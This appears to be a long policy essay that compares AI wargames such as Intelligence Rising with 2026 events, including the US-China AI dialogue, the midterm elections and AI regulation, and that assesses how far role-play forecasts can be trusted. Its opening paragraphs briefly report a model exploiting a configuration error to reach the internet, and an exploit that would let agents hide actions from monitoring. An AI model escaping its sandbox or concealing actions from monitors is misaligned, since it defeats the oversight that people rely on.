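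The same month, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI tested its defences with teams of AI agents, which found previously unknown software flaws and used them to reach the live internet. The company fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring.

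Bloomberg reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The release came days before the stock market debut of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and OpenAI claimed the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

OpenAI therefore delayed under real competition, which no deploying team did in the 43 games. This counts against treating the games' result as a law about how AI companies behave, but it doesn't refute the result. GPT-6.1 Astra was an upgrade to a product OpenAI already sold, and it was nowhere near RTAI. Businesses don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions, so caution was also in OpenAI's commercial interest. A company that believed its next model would decide the race would have much more to lose by waiting.

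The delays also differ greatly in length. In Intelligence Rising, a team that waits normally gives up a whole two-year turn, long enough for a rival six months behind to overtake it easily. OpenAI's training pause lasted 11 days, about 1.5 per cent of a turn. If players could wait a month, some might do so, and the game would then show how long a delay they could tolerate.

Even a voluntary pause leaves outsiders with a verification problem. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Inspectors from a rival state would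 probably get less access than these evaluators did, and their government would be less willing to take a company's word.

### The US-China dialogue

In late September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected it to meet by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* summarises the aims that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed before Trump's November trip to China: to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Players in all four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency had wanted a private channel of this kind before any crisis.

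Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The agreement on military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

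Neither government has slowed its own AI development as a result. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump announced "joint guardrails" but also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). In the games, that belief led the side that was behind to attack.

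The dialogue is an early attempt to build trust compared with the better endings in Intelligence Rising. Its reported terms include no inspections, no pause, and no promise about what the winner of the race would let the loser keep. A rule on human control of weapons could prevent a war that started with a machine's mistake, but it covers only part of the danger in the games, where the people in charge usually ordered the attacks themselves.

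Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war are still lacking. The American and Chinese governments could write some together and play them, with officials representing their own side. A scenario might begin with a false warning from a military AI and a commander who has ten minutes to decide whether to believe it. The players would soon have to define a "major" military action, a term the leaders' reported agreement leaves open. Because that agreement is unwritten, it also depends heavily on the people who reached it, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

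## What happens to AI policy as an election approaches?

The campaign to succeed Trump will be under way long before January 2029 and could change American AI policy. Leaders may be too distracted by the vote to deal with AI. A new government may abandon its predecessor's agreements. Leaders may also speed up AI before the vote to have a success to show. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising often saw distraction and broken agreements, but report no case of leaders speeding up AI to win an election.

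### The election rule

In Intelligence Rising, the United States holds a presidential election every two turns, or four years. A dice roll decides the result, and the facilitator adjusts the odds for circumstances such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how much to adjust for each, so two facilitators could treat the same recession differently.

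American players were preoccupied with elections much of the time. In some games they used the turn before a vote solely to help the president, or a successor from the same party, win. A team has only two policy actions per turn, so it could go two years without making any AI policy. For example, the president might use one action for a tax cut and the other to counter foreign propaganda, while Alphabet reaches the next level of the technology tree.

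Real campaigns also take up a president's time, but officials continue to write rules and watch foreign laboratories. The game's two-year turns exaggerate the distraction. A game covering 10 to 14 years has five to seven turns, and two or three come just before an election. A team that only campaigned in those turns would lose about 40 per cent of its policy actions. With six-month turns, a team that only campaigned in the last two turns before each election would lose 25 per cent.

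The election rule applies only to the American team, so no dice roll can replace China's leader. The facilitators found China more consistent and predictable than the United States in reducing catastrophic risk. Its players put research talent into safety, or had Tencent do so, and raised safety with American companies. Some of this consistency comes from the election rule. Organisers could remove American elections from half the games and see how much of the difference remains.

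### When the presidency changes party

The facilitators judged that elections were especially disruptive when a Republican replaced a Democrat. Other states could no longer rely on American commitments, and these games tended to end badly. In the turn after a change of party, the American team often dropped the previous president's strategy. The change in strategy could be sharper late in the game if AI had become a major political issue. American decisions about how much freedom to give AI companies also tended to follow party lines, so an election could change them abruptly.

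Gruetzemacher and colleagues caution that the damage usually depended on how players portrayed the new president, which varied widely. The facilitators take this variety as a sign of how uncertain the real outcome would be, but it may also reflect who was playing. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain and only 7 in the United States, and even American players had trouble switching parties. A British student playing a Republican president may be relying on British press coverage of Republicans.

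The facilitators also don't report what happened when a Democrat replaced a Republican, so their results can't show whether the new president's party matters or any change of party would do similar damage. Starting half the games under a Republican president would help distinguish these possibilities.

Such reversals have precedents. During the 2024 campaign, Trump pledged to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Mintz's *A Preview of AI Priorities Under the Next Presidential Administration* (2024). He revoked it on the first day of his second term. An executive order is easy to undo because a president can cancel one without Congress. Leaving an international agreement usually has more serious consequences, but in 2018 Trump also withdrew from the nuclear deal that the Obama administration had negotiated with Iran. Trump made both reversals, so they are weak evidence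 of how another Republican would behave.

Even a moderate risk of reversal adds up over a long agreement. In an invented example, each presidential election has a 50 per cent chance of changing the party in power, and a new party has a 60 per cent chance of abandoning an AI agreement. The agreement then has a 70 per cent chance of surviving one election, 49 per cent of surviving two and 34 per cent of surviving three. A Chinese government that expected these odds would offer less in return for an American promise.

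As Friedman argues in his critique of Plan A, monitoring can show whether a country is keeping an agreement, but it doesn't give the country's next leader a reason to keep it. A law with support from both parties would protect the agreement better, because a new president couldn't repeal it alone.

### Could speeding up AI win votes?

There is little evidence that leaders would speed up AI before an election, and most of the exercises had little chance to produce any. The standard schedule of the AI Futures Project's exercise runs from April 2027 to superintelligence in December, a period with no presidential election. The two briefings in RAND's Robot Insurgency are only a week apart.

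Intelligence Rising was better suited to showing it because a strong economy could help the president's party in the election roll. But most teams were already racing, so facilitators could easily have missed a small extra push before a vote. They could look for one by comparing the American team's spending on AI research and company subsidies in pre-election turns with its spending in other turns.

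The main reason to expect such a push comes from economics. In *The Political Business Cycle* (1975), William Nordhaus considered a government that can reduce unemployment quickly by stimulating the economy, but the resulting inflation builds more slowly. Voters judge the government mainly by recent conditions. A government seeking re-election will therefore accept high unemployment early in its term, then stimulate the economy before the vote, so that most of the inflation comes afterwards.

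Nordhaus compared nine countries and found a marked cycle of this kind in the United States, West Germany and New Zealand, but little sign of one in Australia, Canada, Japan or Britain. So a government with a motive to manipulate the economy won't necessarily do it, or be able to.

AI could offer a similar opportunity. A president might shorten a safety review so that an American company can announce AGI in October, or lift a restriction and benefit politically from the rise in share prices. If the model later helps criminals or puts many people out of work, most of the harm may come after the vote.

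Suppose that speeding up AI raises a leader's chance of winning by *p*, and that the leader values office at *V*. The total cost of the decision is *C*, measured in the same units, and voters see a share *s* of it before the election. A leader who cares only about winning will speed up AI if *p* × *V* is greater than *s* × *C*. The following figures are invented, with *V* at 100 and *C* at 30:

| Situation | Change in chance of winning | Share of cost seen before the vote | Electoral benefit | Visible cost | Decision |
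|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harm comes later | +4 points | 10% | 4 | 3 | Speed up |
| Half the harm comes early | +4 points | 50% | 4 | 15 | Don't speed up |
| Voters are afraid of AI | −3 points | 10% | −3 | 3 | Don't speed up |

In the first case, the leader ignores 27 of the 30 units of harm because they come after the vote. A leader who counted all 30 would refuse. Better forecasts could reduce the temptation if voters believed them, because voters could then object to the harm before it happened.

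Trump can't run again in 2028, so he has less to gain personally from an AI success that year than a president seeking re-election would. But that doesn't remove the motive, since players in Intelligence Rising sometimes spent a whole turn trying to elect the president's successor.

There is some evidence of the motive in Washington. Trump regards the AI industry as an engine of the American stock market, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Voters can see share prices before they vote. But if his support followed a political cycle, he would push harder as an election approached. His plan to build data centres faster dates from July 2025, more than a year before the midterms, which looks more like steady support for the industry.

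### Candidates who compete to restrain AI

Public fear can reverse the incentive, as in the third case in the table. In Plan A, AI dominates the 2028 presidential campaign, and both candidates "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail" (quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project announcement).

The reader expects the candidate with the simplest solution to win this contest. One candidate might promise safety audits, the other might answer with compulsory licences, and the first might then propose a ban on new data centres. Promises are easy to make during a campaign, and neither candidate wants to defend unpopular companies. The reader points out that the United States once banned alcohol, although many of the politicians responsible probably disliked the idea.

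This competition could produce strict policies that don't address the danger. A ban on new data centres would do nothing about a dangerous model already running in an existing one. As Friedman argues, the winner might also lack the staff and legal powers to carry out a better plan.

Whether a candidate gains more by speeding up AI or restraining it depends mainly on what voters experience before they vote, and whom they hold responsible. New data centres can bring building work and higher electricity bills long before they help produce any medical discovery. Rising share prices mostly help people who own shares. If AI were increasing jobs and wages, more voters might reward a president who promoted it. A Chinese AI breakthrough just before an election could also make restraint look dangerous.

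Both mechanisms can operate in the same election. A president can approve a project and claim credit for it. A challenger can only make promises, but gains by promising to stop the project if it is unpopular. Pollsters could estimate how a candidate's position on AI affects her support by describing her to two random groups, changing only whether she wants faster AI or stricter limits on it. They would then compare how many people in each group would vote for her.

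Campaign money gives candidates another reason to take a side. In 2026, two rival groups spent heavily on congressional races. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, supports stricter AI regulation and spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, prefers lighter regulation and spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, compared with 41 of the 48 Leading the Future backed.

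Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so these rates don't show that supporting the industry was more popular. The primary defeat of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, is more informative. He lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. But legislators elsewhere may remember only that he regulated AI and then faced an $8 million campaign against him.

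### Policies that come late and fade

Governments in Intelligence Rising were often slow to act even when no election was near. Their players usually responded to harm from AI products that companies had already released. Some were still working on misinformation, data rules or autonomous weapons while companies pursued mass automation or RTAI. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, global stability falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unaddressed harms and hostile actions between the United States and China.

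Elections can explain only part of this. The Chinese team didn't have to win one, yet the facilitators describe slow policy as a problem for governments in general. The game's design also lets companies get ahead of slow governments. The players also reported that they struggled to think of effective policies, and that even the policies they adopted in advance were often too modest for what came next.

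The facilitators say that cars were regulated for about a century before death rates began to level off, and that social media went unregulated for more than a decade. In the game, a government that took ten years to regulate AI would often still be working on its first law when RTAI arrived.

In some games, governments took strong early steps on AI safety and then turned to other goals. The facilitators worry that real governments could become complacent in the same way and stop funding safety work until a serious accident revived their interest. This can happen without an election, because a minister who has just passed a law may feel that the problem is solved.

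Governments can also weaken a policy under pressure. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a milder one that relies on giving people notice. Before the replacement, Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the original law, though no court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The same governor signed both laws, so a change of party can't explain why the law was weakened.

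AI was an issue in American elections from the first or second turn, but it decided a presidential election in only a few games, near the end of play. By then, public demand for caution may come too late. If a company deploys RTAI in the last turn, a president elected to stop it has almost no time to act.

### Before the November 2026 midterms

American voters noticed AI earlier than this. In September 2024, Kamala Harris became the first candidate to mention it in a general-election presidential debate, according to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI*. In an NBC exit poll at the midterms two years later, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* also reports that campaigns and outside groups spent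 $173 million on advertisements about data centres, nearly all negative.

Before the election, much of the federal debate was about whether to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard.

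Some members of both parties were willing to override state laws for a limited time. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covered only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would have stopped states from adding their own rules for those developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

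Shortly before Congress went into recess, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to keep members in Washington until they had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Members use such recesses to campaign, so this is a fairly direct example of an election competing with AI policy for time. It doesn't show that the election prevented a law, because Congress also failed to pass a safety law for the most advanced models in 2025, when there were no midterms.

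In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that relies largely on internal and external auditors. It let the president show voters he was doing something about AI without forcing any company to slow down. That would have been useful before an election whether he wanted to protect the industry or was worried about public fear of AI, so we can't infer from the timing which motive was stronger.

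### What the vote changed

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In Texas and Ohio, where many data centres are being built, Gina Hinojosa and Sherrod Brown beat Republican incumbents after campaigning on voters' unease about the construction, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler). More than 30 local measures to restrict data centres also passed.

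These results fit the idea that candidates can win votes by restraining AI, but they don't prove that AI caused the Democratic victory. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. A voter can call AI a major factor and still vote for the party she would have chosen anyway. The local measures also don't represent the country evenly, since 21 of those that passed were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*.

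People may also restrict data centres because of noise or electricity bills without wanting to slow AI research. But two-thirds of voters in the exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good. Candidates from both parties campaigned on electricity bills, AI-related job losses and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

Election results can alter a policy before the new Congress is seated. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The coming Democratic majority is a plausible reason for the change, because the bill had the same sponsors and faced the same president as in July.

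Hashim expects Congress to go further in the first months of 2027 and require the government to test and approve the most powerful models. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. But Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted, the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

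Hashim thinks the defeat may persuade Trump to sign a bill he would have rejected a year earlier, particularly if AI companies soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. But the Associated Press reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back. He also can't run again, so he has less reason to follow public opinion unless he wants to help his party in 2028.

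Disputes within the new majority could also delay AI policy. Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, but several incoming committee leaders in the House have lobbied against one to protect their own authority, according to Lau and colleagues. Players in Intelligence Rising never faced this obstacle, since two or three people usually decided for the whole American government, but they were still often slow to decide.

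So far, the vote has had no clear effect on the pace of AI. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary local bans could affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Revell reports that analysts still expected strong spending on AI in 2027. Both forecasts could be right if companies moved their projects to other states or abroad.

The 2028 presidential election will test whether a new president would abandon an AI agreement more directly than the midterms, which leave Trump in office. Positions for 2028 are already forming. Quartz's *Potential Democratic and Republican candidates are beginning to stake out positions* describes a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of AI companies to fund payments to Americans. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) predicted in May that anti-AI candidates would emerge in both parties.

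Intelligence Rising has no midterm elections, although every two-year turn would contain either a midterm or a presidential vote. The designers could add a roll for control of Congress. If the president's party lost, the president's team would keep its two policy actions, but any action that needed a new law would also need the other party's agreement. To make a treaty with China, the team would then have to win over opponents at home before the next presidential election, and it could no longer promise American cooperation simply by choosing it.

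## How far can the results of repeated games be trusted?

The evidence for the election pattern, like that for the racing and the theft, comes largely from the memories of Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. They helped design Intelligence Rising, ran the 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, and wrote the study with Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games.

### Three facilitators and 17 forms

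The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, recording who had played, whether the rules had changed before or during play, and what had happened at each stage of the story. Facilitators also ranked the presence of eleven themes, including espionage, military threats, agreements and competition for researchers. They completed the form for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

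Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder. The three agreed on their research questions, and each wrote a separate list of answers. In a group session, they sorted all the answers into clusters on an online board, named the clusters and added observations as they talked. That session produced the twelve recurring patterns.

Writing the lists separately made it harder for one person's opinion to dominate. But the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their reflections are not independent. The form may also have influenced what they remembered. Someone who has to rate espionage after every game will probably remember it, but over nearly four years could easily forget a pattern that isn't on the form.

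The facilitators' recollections are good enough to establish that an event happened in some games, such as China seizing Taiwan's chip factories. Their explanations are also useful hypotheses. Their recollections are much less reliable on how often an event happened, and the study mostly uses words such as "often" and "quite a few" instead of counts. A nuclear war in the last ten minutes is easier to remember than a quiet treaty in the second turn, so the facilitators may overestimate how often wars occurred. The study also cannot show that a particular rule caused a result, because nobody varied the rules.

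The finding that no team delayed RTAI over imminent safety concerns is more reliable than most, because the facilitators would probably remember one that did.

### What 43 games can rule out

Suppose a team delays with probability *p* in each game, and the games are independent. The chance of seeing no delay in *n* games is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the record, known as the 95 per cent upper bound:

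*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent games without a delay | Upper bound on the chance of a delay |
|---|---|
| 43 | 7% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |

If the 43 games were independent, never seeing a team delay would mean that delay is rare. But the games shared their rules, their three facilitators and many of the same social circles. If they are equivalent to only 10 independent games, teams might delay a quarter of the time and the facilitators could still, by chance, never have seen it.

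The figure of 10 is an illustration, but it doesn't require an extreme assumption. Survey statisticians adjust for groups of similar observations by dividing the number of observations, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* measures how alike its members are, from 0 to 1. Three facilitators with about 14 games each and an *r* of 0.25 would reduce 43 games to about 10. The study doesn't contain the data needed to estimate *r*. The starting number should also be a little below 43, because a few games ended before anyone built RTAI, so nobody in them had the chance to delay.

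Even the lower bound applies only to another game of the same kind. A thousand independent games without a delay would bring it down to 0.3 per cent. Running more games reduces the effect of luck, but any mistake in the rules is repeated in every game. If teams refused to wait because the game was about to end, for example, that figure could not be applied to a company whose world continues the next day.

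### Students, game theorists and real disputes

Researchers can test whether role-players behave like the people they portray by comparing their decisions with the known outcome of a real dispute. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, did this with six disputes in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002). For each dispute, all participants received the same description and the same list of possible decisions. Some students and experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, picked the decision they thought most likely. Other students took roles, met in groups and argued until they reached a decision or ran out of time.

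Critics suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better. Green responded with three new disputes of kinds that game theorists had themselves tried to predict, reported in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005). The table combines them with five of the original six and gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision:

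| Dispute | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
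| Iraq and Syria over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Few people would have guessed this result. Green and his colleague J. Scott Armstrong asked 77 people interested in conflict how accurate they expected forecasts from each method to be, and the median answers were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-play.

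Green left out the sixth original dispute, about a drug company's dangerous product, because the players represented only the company's board. Game theorists had done better than role-players on it, by 84 per cent to 76. After the results were known, Armstrong argued for leaving it out, which is usually a reason for suspicion, but the omission changes little here. With the drug dispute included, role-play still leads by 63 per cent to 37.

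Acting out a conflict seems to improve predictions more than thinking about the roles does. In *Role thinking*, a follow-up by Green and Armstrong on nine conflicts, naval postgraduate students and younger undergraduates tried to think themselves into each party's position. They were right 31 and 33 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while groups that acted out the roles were right 60 per cent of the time. Recalling similar past conflicts and predicting from those also helped, with 45 per cent correct, according to Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*.

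The evidence comes from only eight disputes, and for six of them the researchers compiled the option lists after the conflict was over. A badly written list could hint at the answer, though such a hint should also have helped the game theorists and the students using their own judgement. Only 21 of the 558 game theorists Green first approached supplied usable forecasts, and there is no sign that they built formal models. Armstrong's commentary, *Assessing Game Theory* (2012), praises the unusually large improvement in accuracy, but it isn't an independent endorsement because he had collected much of the role-play data.

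Another objection, from Gary Bolton, is that designers need game theory to create a role-play. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post about a response to Green by the researcher G. Wright, summarises his argument. Someone must decide who the parties are and what they want. For a past pay dispute, newspaper reports and the negotiators can supply this information. In an AI game, designers must also invent what the technology can do.

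Wright suspects that role-play works because it reminds people of conflicts they have lived through. If so, AI games should be most believable when the players bargain, bluff or lose patience. Nobody has lived through a negotiation with a superintelligence, so the moves of someone playing a superintelligence deserve much less weight. Including specialists may not solve this. Wright and a colleague reviewed 20 studies of expert judgement and found good performance in 6, in fields such as weather forecasting, and poor performance in 9. They concluded that experts do well when the task matches their experience and lets them learn good judgement. Specialists in RTAI have never seen an example of it, so they can't check their predictions against what happened, as weather forecasters can the next day.

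The disputes Green studied were also much simpler than most AI games. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020) recommends role-play mainly for conflicts between two parties responding to large changes. In Intelligence Rising, four teams can invent their own policies over several turns. If each of five successive decisions independently matched reality 62 per cent of the time, the whole sequence would match only 9 per cent of the time. Green's results therefore give more support to a game about one decision, such as whether China accepts a proposed treaty, than to a story covering ten years.

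The most common result of several role-plays matched the real decision in seven of the eight disputes. The exception was the artists' protest, where only 4 of 14 groups reached the real decision. If more groups had behaved the same way, running them would only have increased confidence in the wrong answer.

### Vietnam, the Gulf and an electricity company

During the 1960s, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a series of games about Southeast Asia called Sigma. In September 1964, senior officials and officers played one in which the United States bombed North Vietnam more and more heavily. In the game, the bombing failed to break North Vietnam's will, and the United States was drawn further into a ground war. Six months later, President Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign and sent the first marine combat units. By 1968, more than half a million American troops were in Vietnam, and the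 North was still fighting.

The officials had received a good warning, and the government went ahead anyway. But they could fairly ask whether Hanoi held out in the game because its leaders really would, or because the umpires assumed they would. The same doubt arises when a facilitator decides that a Chinese cyberattack succeeds. Organisers can partly answer it by showing which rulings the result depended on.

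Sigma is also weaker evidence for wargames in general than it looks in hindsight, because people remember it for having matched later events. To estimate how often such games are right, a researcher would need to score all the games on a subject, including the forgotten ones.

Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had a similar experience. Before a change in the market, its executives role-played the managers of competing generators. The players' behaviour contradicted the executives' beliefs about the market, so the executives ignored the result. Their trading manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". It would have been more useful to ask which beliefs the players' behaviour had contradicted, and whether real competitors might behave the same way.

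In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise, the organisers overrode an unwelcome result. The exercise cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired marine general, commanded the enemy in a fictional war in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle to avoid electronic surveillance, then attacked with missiles and small boats, sinking 16 American ships in the simulation.

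The organisers refloated the fleet and continued. They had a practical reason to restart, because thousands of real troops were waiting to practise their part. Some people also complained that the simulation had made the surprise attack too easy. But the organisers later restricted what Van Riper's forces could do, including when they could fire on American aircraft, and he gave up his command in protest. The American victory that followed therefore did not test whether the American plan could beat an opponent who could act freely.

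Restarting a game is reasonable if the organisers report both results and keep them separate. The form for Intelligence Rising includes a question about changes to the format during play, which readers would need to know about. For the 26 games without a form, that information may be lost.

### What better records would reveal

Before play starts, everyone could write down how likely they think a treaty, a war or a delay is. If the facilitator expected a race with 90 per cent confidence and got one, the game may just have reproduced the facilitator's beliefs. A result that surprised both the facilitator and the players would be more interesting. Avin and colleagues asked players in the debrief which developments had surprised them, but people who know the outcome tend to remember having expected it.

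Real organisations could record their intentions as well. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file dated plans for specified emergencies. Each plan would state what would trigger a response, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. Game organisers could give a company's plan to the person playing its chief executive and see how long the player sticks to it once a rival pulls ahead. If most players abandon the plan in the same month, the company learns that it may not keep to the plan either.

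Organisers could test how much a game's result depends on its facilitator by removing the rulings from the record and asking three independent adjudicators to make their own. The adjudicators would probably disagree to some extent. When Green asked five people to rate how useful each possible forecast of a dispute would have been, given the real outcome, their agreement scored only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Those raters knew how the dispute had ended, whereas adjudicators of an AI game have to judge events that have never happened. Organisers should therefore publish the range of the rulings along with the average.

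Someone who doesn't know the organisers' theory could use a full transcript to examine why teams refused to delay. The teams might have discussed China for half an hour, or they might have wanted to see the final roll before leaving. Officials may speak less freely when recorded, so organisers could publish the transcript with roles in place of names.

The best way to find out what a rule does is to change it and keep the rest of the scenario the same, but this takes many games. Suppose 20 groups know which turn is the last and another 20 don't. If no team delays in the first set and four do in the second, luck could still plausibly explain the difference. With five delays instead of four, chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, just under 5 per cent of the time. The 43 games on record took almost 200 hours to play, and 40 more full games would take about as long.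 Organisers could save most of that time by giving every group the same history and having them play only the final two turns.

Repeating a game with different player pools would show whether a pattern depends on who plays. Green's students did well on the dispute between Iraq and Syria even though they weren't Middle East specialists and he had disguised the countries. In the steel investment dispute, he gave eight groups "natural leaders" as chairmen and people good with numbers in the financial and planning roles. Five of these groups predicted the real decision, as did five of the other nine. Careful casting may therefore matter less in a short dispute with a clear briefing than in a long game where players must invent a country's policy.

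If Chinese diplomats, American engineers and British students all race to develop AI in a game, their nationality and profession are less likely to be the reason. All three groups might still be responding to the same victory conditions, so to check, organisers would need to change the rules as well as the players.

Organisers should also publish the games that went wrong, including sessions where players rejected the premise or the expected pattern didn't appear. If they announced the full list of games in advance, readers could spot omissions. With the full record, readers could see that a treaty had held in, say, 6 of 40 games and look for what those games had in common.

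### Hundreds of futures by computer

A wargame usually explores one pace of AI progress in detail. In Robust Decision Making, a method developed at RAND, analysts choose some policies and a standard of success, build a computer model that connects the policies to outcomes, and run it hundreds of times, varying assumptions such as the pace of progress. They then look for the conditions under which each policy fails, revise the policy and try again. Mengesha recommends this approach when people can't agree on a forecast, because they can still look for a policy that works under most of their assumptions.

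The following example is invented. Two governments will pause AI development only if inspection equipment is ready before superintelligence arrives. The equipment takes from 1 to 20 months to build, and superintelligence arrives from 1 to 25 months after the first superhuman coder. Taking every combination in whole months gives 500 futures:

| When work on the equipment begins | Futures in which it is ready in time |
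|---|---|
| When the superhuman coder appears | 290 of 500 |
| 6 months earlier | 395 of 500 |
| 12 months earlier | 464 of 500 |

With a year's head start, the plan fails only if superintelligence comes within eight months and the equipment takes at least 13 months. A planner could look for faster equipment or prepare another response for that case. The analysts chose the range of futures and counted each one equally, so the plan's success in 93 per cent of them doesn't mean it has a 93 per cent chance of success.

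This calculation varies the pace that players of the AI 2027 exercise have to accept, but it assumes that both governments will pause as soon as the inspectors are ready. In a game, a person playing the President might decide to finish the American system first, or a person playing China might refuse to let inspectors into a military laboratory. Analysts could add such moves to the model and run all 500 futures again to find the conditions under which they would ruin the plan.

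The computer's runs also have the same weakness as repeated games. All 500 use the same model, so if the model leaves out theft or war, every run will too, however much the dates vary.

### Changing players' minds

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that Intelligence Rising can change players' beliefs considerably. Their evidence is the facilitators' impressions from talking to players during and just after the games. The facilitators thought players became more willing to discuss AI that transforms society and took cybersecurity and computing power more seriously. They also thought many players became more humble about planning after watching other teams wreck their strategies. A separate study was to measure these effects with surveys and interviews.

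Some of the apparent change in players' concerns may come from the game's structure. Players usually worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms early on and about catastrophe later, but the technology tree also introduces more dangerous AI as the game goes on. Even a player who was convinced of the catastrophic risks before the game would show the same shift, because there is no radically transformative AI (RTAI) to worry about in the first turn.

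Players resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators think this might be a sound judgement about markets or a failure of imagination, and they point to the power of the East India Company in the 1700s. The game's results can't show which explanation is right, because the designers' rules determine how fast a company grows.

Running the game for years also changed the facilitators' minds, leaving them much more worried about a war over AI. They had seen players attack in ways no single designer could have planned, which is a good reason to study the danger. But they had written the rules that made second place so frightening, so they were partly learning how their own rules worked.

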